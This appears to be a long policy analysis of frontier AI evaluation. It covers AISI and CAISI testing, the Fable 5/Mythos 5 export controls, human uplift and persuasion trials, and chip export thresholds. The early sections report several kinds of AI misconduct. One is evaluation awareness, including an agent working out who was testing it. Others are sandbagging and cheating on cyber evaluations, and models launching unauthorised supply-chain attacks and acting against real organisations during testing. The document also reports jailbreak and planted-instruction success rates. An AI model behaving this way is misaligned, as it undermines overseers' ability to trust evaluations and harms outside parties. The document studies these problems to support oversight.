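A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. The clues that allow such inferences are hard to remove completely because an artificial network has to differ from a real one in some way.

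The concern about models recognising tests is that they might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team hides something in a model and another team looks for it. Sandbagging can only make a model look less capable than it is, so evaluation awareness mainly casts doubt on tests that find no dangerous capability. If a model breaks into a network during a test, that is still strong evidence that it has the ability.

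A finding that a model has a capability can be wrong if the model cheated on the test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem in tests of how a model chooses to behave than in tests of what it can do. In September 2026, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If Astra recognised that these were simulations, it may have behaved better than it would in a real company because someone was watching, or worse because nobody could get hurt. The attack rate alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

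### UK AISI's simulated network attack

AISI's cyber tests are the most detailed that any government has made public. The simpler ones are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

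These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. If both had the same true success rate, results at least this far apart would occur about a quarter of the time.

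A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an organisation with industrial control equipment, provides better evidence that the newer version was stronger. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network. Within weeks, the newer version, which had the same name, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so it would have been a mistake to rule out this capability based on the April failure.

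In AISI's two simulations, the models start with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, so a model could complete both simulations every time without showing that it meets that threshold. AISI is now adding active defences, partly because the undefended networks are becoming too easy for the tests to distinguish between the best models.

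AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using a separate set of short, self-contained problems. The measure is similar to METR's, but AISI focuses on the 80% success rate. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

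The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. The tasks are a bigger problem, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell whether the two new models had started a faster trend. AISI also says that the data cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The approximate rate is enough for a government deciding whether companies should improve their security now, but it is hardly relevant to deciding whether to withhold one model.

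Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it was released. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, which partly supports the comparison. But the lack of a catastrophe shows little about what either model can do, because safeguards may have stopped attackers, or attackers may not yet have learned to use the models well.

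### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, is a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests American models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and also evaluates foreign models. Its best-known published study, from 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4).

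CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American model on almost all the performance tests, most of all in software engineering and cybersecurity. The gap in security was even larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by testers. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party.

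Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's results showed why it was dangerous to rely on foreign AI, but the tests don't support a claim that broad. A model that is easy to jailbreak is a risk whichever country it comes from, and testing models from one Chinese company cannot show that nationality is the cause. The choice of comparison models also matters. Anyone can run DeepSeek's models because the company publishes their weights, but gpt-oss was the only American model in the study with published weights. The comparison is useful for a company choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-5. To find out whether Chinese developers take less care, CAISI would have needed to test more American and European models with published weights.

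In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. This finding is easier to defend because it covers only one capability and two governments took part. AISI published it on its website after the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

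In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, which anyone could use, a filter passes sensitive requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber experts and infrastructure providers.

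An Amazon researcher then reported an apparent bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

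On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He allowed a list of companies and government agencies, and their foreign employees, to use it without a licence. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

The two sides disagreed about what the original finding showed. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had also reviewed a demonstration, in which the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find these without a jailbreak. A security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak.

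The government's case is harder to reconstruct because it did not publish its letter of 12 June. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. This complaint about the company's conduct does not indicate how dangerous the model was. Another report attributed the controls partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account had a single source, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

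Even if the jailbreak worked as officials feared, it would show only that one safeguard had failed. Giving other models the same software to examine could have shown whether the failure gave attackers anything new. Anthropic says it did this, but it had an obvious interest in the result. An independent office with access to the models could probably have repeated the comparison in a few days.

CAISI was such an office, and it seems to have tested the model shortly before Anthropic switched it off. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, also received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that these tests apparently had little influence on the decision, and describes a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, and CAISI's results might have supported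 either side. Still, the account fits CAISI's legal position, since other agencies and AI companies have no duty to act on its findings.

Better tests would not have settled what the government was trying to prevent. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, under which the government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something not available elsewhere, from a capability-based approach, under which it can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first. The second is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could justify restricting almost any advanced model. Hoefer also observes that the government had the means to test models but no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Without one, a developer cannot know in advance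 what it has to show, and nobody else can check whether officials treated two similar models alike.

### Less evidence in public

The government had begun to restrict public evidence before the dispute over Fable 5. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models internally. OpenAI was among the companies that defended the office. Developers may prefer a civilian tester they know to an unfamiliar security agency.

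CAISI had little political protection. In April, the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In November, the Associated Press reported through ABC News that the office, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent head. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could now alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. There is no proof that either has happened, but as long as CAISSI publishes no assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have altered any.

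The office still issues guidance. In October 2026, it joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that act outside their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This guidance helps developers, but the public learns nothing from it about any particular model.

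Britain publishes far more. According to Transformer, AISI has about six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

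The companies' goodwill may not be enough if their own government objects. According to news reports in September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The following month, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI, which produces much of the world's public evidence about dangerous capabilities, could therefore lose access to the models at any time.

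AISI has also acknowledged that testing models before release is no longer enough. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it writes that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now arise earlier, during development. AISI had seen this in its own testing, when agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. A release threshold does not protect against harm that a model does during testing. AISI is responding by developing best practice with the industry, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to make any of this compulsory.

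### How much evidence to require

The secrecy in Washington and the June controls both bear on a dispute about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence can itself distort policy. If regulators act only on well-documented risks, they will neglect those that are hard to study. Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985. They argue that regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence. They set out 15 goals for doing so and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do substantially more.

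The historical cases show that companies can misuse a demand for proof. They are less helpful for deciding when to believe an early warning, because the warnings in both cases were right. The evidence about tobacco also came from people who had already fallen ill. For an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, regulators mostly have capability tests, and they want to act before anyone is harmed.

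How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that restricting a harmless model costs 1 unit, and that restricting a dangerous one prevents harm worth 20 units, after subtracting the cost of the restriction. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is worthwhile when

20p > 1 − p,

which means that p must exceed 1/21, or about 5%. A government that waited until it was 95% certain would be far too slow. This is the best case for Casper and colleagues' position, and it becomes stronger if the harm is irreversible.

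But suppose attackers could get most of the same help from other models, so that the restriction prevents only a tenth of the harm, or 2.1 units instead of 21. The net benefit is then 1.1 units, and p must exceed 1/2.1, or about 48%, to justify the restriction. The evidence that justified action in the first case may be much too weak in the second. Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 was therefore relevant to the June decision, even for an official who cared only about preventing attacks. If the official objected that every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others, and that the government has to start somewhere, that would support a rule covering all comparable models, but the order of 12 June named two products from one company.

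Restrictions also do more harm the longer they last, so a brief pause, such as the 18-day June controls, can be reasonable on evidence that would not justify a permanent ban. But the government should use the pause to get better evidence. For Fable 5, that would have meant an independent comparison with other models and a test of the repaired safeguards, with at least a summary for the public. Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to appropriate safeguards but gives the public no evidence for them.

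Casper and colleagues' argument therefore supports collecting evidence early more convincingly than it supports acting without evidence. By that standard, telling CAISI to stop publishing was a worse mistake than imposing the controls, because the controls ended within three weeks, while CAISI had not resumed publishing its assessments by November.

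## Trials with human participants

The tests that companies and governments run before a release mostly examine the model alone, although many of the harms they worry about require a person to act on what the model writes. For those harms, the relevant quantity is uplift, the improvement in people's own performance, which a model's score does not measure. A model that correctly answers 90% of questions about a laboratory procedure still adds little if people can find most of the same answers with a search engine, don't know what to ask, cannot tell which answers are wrong, or keep contaminating their samples. The score can also lead to an underestimate of uplift, since a patient user may break a problem into parts that the model can handle.

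Researchers express uplift in several ways that are easy to confuse. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 17% with it, the difference is 12 percentage points and the risk ratio is 17/5 = 3.4. The odds ratio, which compares successes with failures in each group, is (17/83)/(5/95) = 3.9.

### How a randomised trial works

People who already use AI differ from people who don't in other ways, such as skill and enthusiasm, so comparing the two groups is easy but may reflect those differences rather than the effect of AI. METR (2026), discussing its survey of AI users, notes that evidence from ordinary use is plentiful but typically suffers from such selection effects. Random assignment makes any other differences between the groups a matter of chance, which statistical methods can account for.

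Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus and unrelated materials. An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers.

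The control condition determines what the trial measures. Here, the control group could use the internet but no AI, so the trial measured how much AI helped beyond what people could already get from sources such as search engines and YouTube. The AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. If the control group had used older public models, the trial would have measured what the newest models add to the help attackers already have, which was the question in the dispute over Fable 5. Keeping a control group free of AI is becoming harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such studies, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Four control participants still admitted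 using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The primary endpoint is the outcome researchers name in advance as the main test, so that they cannot pick whichever result looks best afterwards. In this trial it was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

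The main analysis counted all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, including the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions. This choice can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Among all participants, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). But people who stay for eight weeks are not a random subset of participants, and AI may have influenced who stayed.

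### Four successes against five

On the primary endpoint, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. "No significant difference" means only that chance could explain the result, and with nine successes in total, chance could explain even a large difference between the groups.

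A trial's statistical power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that compares two success rates, p₁ and p₂, needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives about 317, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their one-sided test, which looked only for a benefit, would have needed about 250. Even if twice as many people had succeeded with AI as without it, ten against five, that test would have given a P value of about 0.14 and the headline would again have been "no significant difference".

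The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which 75 people per group are enough. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts from this companion survey of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

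The trial rules out these larger effects. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks, and a result as low as the four who did would have been extremely unlikely. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate ends at about 13%. A government worried that the models of mid-2025 had already turned novices into competent virologists can take this as reassuring and fairly strong evidence that they had not.

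Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related and uses the results for each task to help estimate the effects on the others. For a typical task, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and it gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But only people who complete one step can go on to the next, so an early lead tends to persist, and the 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The team chose the Bayesian analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It makes a modest benefit likely, but only a new trial could confirm one.

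*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ten participants, concludes that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and describe how AI changes the way people work, arguing that regulators do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. Such descriptions help explain why people fail, but company safety thresholds do lead to go/no-go decisions, and a study of ten people cannot distinguish an uplift of 1.4 from one of 4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes a more useful recommendation, that reports of small studies should state which effects the study could and could not have detected.

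### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known trial in software had a clearer result, which almost nobody had predicted. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Randomising tasks instead of people lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI, so they need fewer people to detect an effect, though the results still describe only these 16 developers.

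With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI were somewhat harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using time estimates the developers had made before the coin flip. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

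The developers' misjudgment of AI's effect probably applies more widely than the slowdown itself. These developers knew their large, old projects extremely well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may save a lot of time. But if experienced professionals can misjudge the effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, employees' survey answers about how much faster AI makes them are weak evidence of its actual effect.

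METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 25% overall, assuming all the tasks took equally long without AI, but a trial that included only the unaffected tasks would show no saving.

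METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made participation less attractive. Task times had become hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates and that developers gain more from AI than in early 2025. This reasoning is sound, but it establishes only the direction of the error, not its size. The trial cannot distinguish a saving of 20% from one of 60%, and forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research depend on that difference.

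### AI against expert persuaders

Human trials of persuasion have found large effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and UK AISI, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. A computer randomly assigned each of them to discuss the proposal with an AI model or a human persuader or, as a control, to chat with an AI about a neutral topic. They were not told whether they were talking to a person.

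To get strong performances from the human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament to find the best members of the public, offered prizes of up to £1,000, and recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
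|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, in which the AI models did slightly better. Coaching, which showed debaters what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, did not make them significantly more persuasive. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI's messages to about 50 words and delayed them by about a minute and a half. Without these limits, the AI wrote almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as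 accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 7 pence.

The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants were also paid to stay in a conversation with a stranger, whereas voters are not. The trials therefore support the claim that AI is better than experts at persuading people by text, but they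 are much weaker evidence about whether it could swing an election.

These trials compare AI with people, rather than people with and without AI, so strictly speaking they do not measure uplift. This is the right comparison for a campaign that can replace its canvassers with a model. The design also helps to explain the size of the effect, because the model's text is the whole intervention and no inexperienced user has to ask the right questions or carry out the advice.

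### Why the laboratory and the question sets disagree

AI looks much more powerful on biology question sets than in the laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the wet-lab trial.

Novices also do much better on such questions with AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based tasks and found that those with AI were "4.16× more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

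The study's design is weaker than the wet-lab trial's. Only ten people did the written question sets, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time, so the claim that novices with AI outperform experts is less secure than the claim that AI greatly improves novices' performance.

Company trials of planning tasks, also done on paper, have had widely varying results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most mild uplift, and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold. Novices who used Opus 4 in the wet-lab trial gained far less. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's planning trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under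 stricter safeguards.

The age of the models cannot explain this difference, because Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used largely the same generation, including o3 and Opus 4. The wet-lab trial gives mixed support to a more popular explanation, that laboratory work takes manual skill which people cannot learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the clearest sign of a benefit from AI was in growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because of the manual skill involved. The models were least helpful with assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. These are errors of knowledge, which better models could correct even if participants became no more skilful.

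Some of the gap also comes from people not using the models as well as they could. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more successful, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are stuck may also ask more questions.

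The two kinds of study also measure success differently. Question sets are scored on each answer separately, but the wet-lab endpoint required three successes in a row. If someone has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, their chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Raising each chance to 50% would nearly double that to 12.5%, but a trial of 153 people would probably not detect the improvement. Part of the disagreement between the studies may therefore be statistical. The question sets show that the models have dangerous knowledge, but they are a poor guide to how many novices can use it.

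### Results about last year's models

Four new frontier models came out during the wet-lab trial, and its results appeared six months after it ended. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon on METR's software tasks was about six times that of o3. A reassuring result for models from mid-2025 therefore cannot justify weaker safeguards for models from late 2026. The lag is shorter when participants' tasks are short. Conversations in the persuasion experiments took about 15 minutes, so Hackenburg and colleagues could add newer models as they went and published a month after the last experiment.

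Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so in his METR post Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from releases. These trials would check whether the faster automated tests still predict what people can do. When evidence is needed constantly, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as each model comes out. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between his figures for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. He accepts that the plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

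For software, METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot withhold. Fixed tasks would remove one source of bias but lose the realism that made the first trial persuasive.

These plans all still need enough participants. Righetti points out that adding another model to a trial is simple, but each model needs its own group, which means hundreds more people when the baseline success rate is 6.6%. Choosing an endpoint with a higher baseline would help more. If 30% of novices succeed at a task without AI, about 40 people per group are enough to detect a doubling. Small pilots could identify such tasks before each trial. Researchers would then have to show that success at one task predicts success at the whole workflow, and nine completions are too few to establish that.

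## Chip specifications as export thresholds

An official deciding whether chips may be exported to China can look up their speed on a data sheet, without having to wait for results as researchers running a human trial do. The United States has based its chip controls on such figures since October 2022. It has several times changed which figures count, twice because Nvidia had designed a chip that stayed within the existing limits.

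### Total processing performance

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The export rules define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. Manufacturers' data sheets already count both, so in practice TPP is the advertised peak speed times the bit length, the number of binary digits that store each number. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 gives 989.5 × 16, or about 15,830.

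TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by their bit length, which keeps a chip from scoring higher simply for working with shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is the same at both lengths. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

The values below come from the manufacturers' specifications. Secondary sources disagree on some of them, and one likely reason is that Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives the 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that skips half the multiplications if enough of the model's weights are zero. The export rules use the speed without the shortcut, so anyone who copies the larger figure gets a TPP twice as high as it should be. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with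 other chips, summed over both directions.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | about 900 |

### The A800 and H800

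The October 2022 rule restricted chips that reached both 4,800 on an early version of TPP and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s. The A100 was 4% above the first limit and exactly at the second. A designer could avoid the rule by lowering either figure. Nvidia lowered the A100's interconnect bandwidth to 400 GB/s, left its AI arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800.

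Limiting the interconnect made sense because the thousands of chips that train a large model exchange results at every step. But how much time they lose to a slow connection depends on the software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that did much of the communication while the chips were calculating. The H800 was also about three times as fast at arithmetic as the A100, the chip the limits were meant to block.

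### Performance density and the H20

A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, replaced these criteria. Companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rejected that complaint but simplified the calculation. It dropped the interconnect limit, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China. The bureau would normally refuse these licences, which ended sales of the A800 and H800.

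A manufacturer could also have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling the customer several small chips in place of a large one. The new rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only silicon made with advanced transistors). The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only about 3,960 but the same density.

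| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Licence, or advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence, or advance notice to the bureau |

Under these limits, the fastest uncontrolled chip made from one piece of silicon had a TPP just under 2,400 and was large enough to keep its density under 3.2. Chip factories can print a piece of at most about 858 mm², so a single-piece chip with a TPP of 2,400 would have a density of at least 2.8, which is inside the controlled range. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

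The H20's arithmetic speed is only 15% of the H100's. But the export rule set no limit on memory bandwidth and no longer limited interconnect speed, and Nvidia took advantage of both gaps. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and it exchanges data with other chips more than twice as fast as the H800, which the same rule had banned.

### Where memory matters more than arithmetic

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates an answer, because it produces one token at a time and the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each token. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, the chip reads 70 GB per token. This takes the H100 21 milliseconds at 3,350 GB per second and the H20 17.5 milliseconds at 4,000 GB per second. The arithmetic for each token, about 140 billion operations, takes even the H20 only half a millisecond. The H20 can therefore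 produce up to 57 tokens per second for a single user and the H100 up to 48, although the H100's TPP is almost seven times as high.

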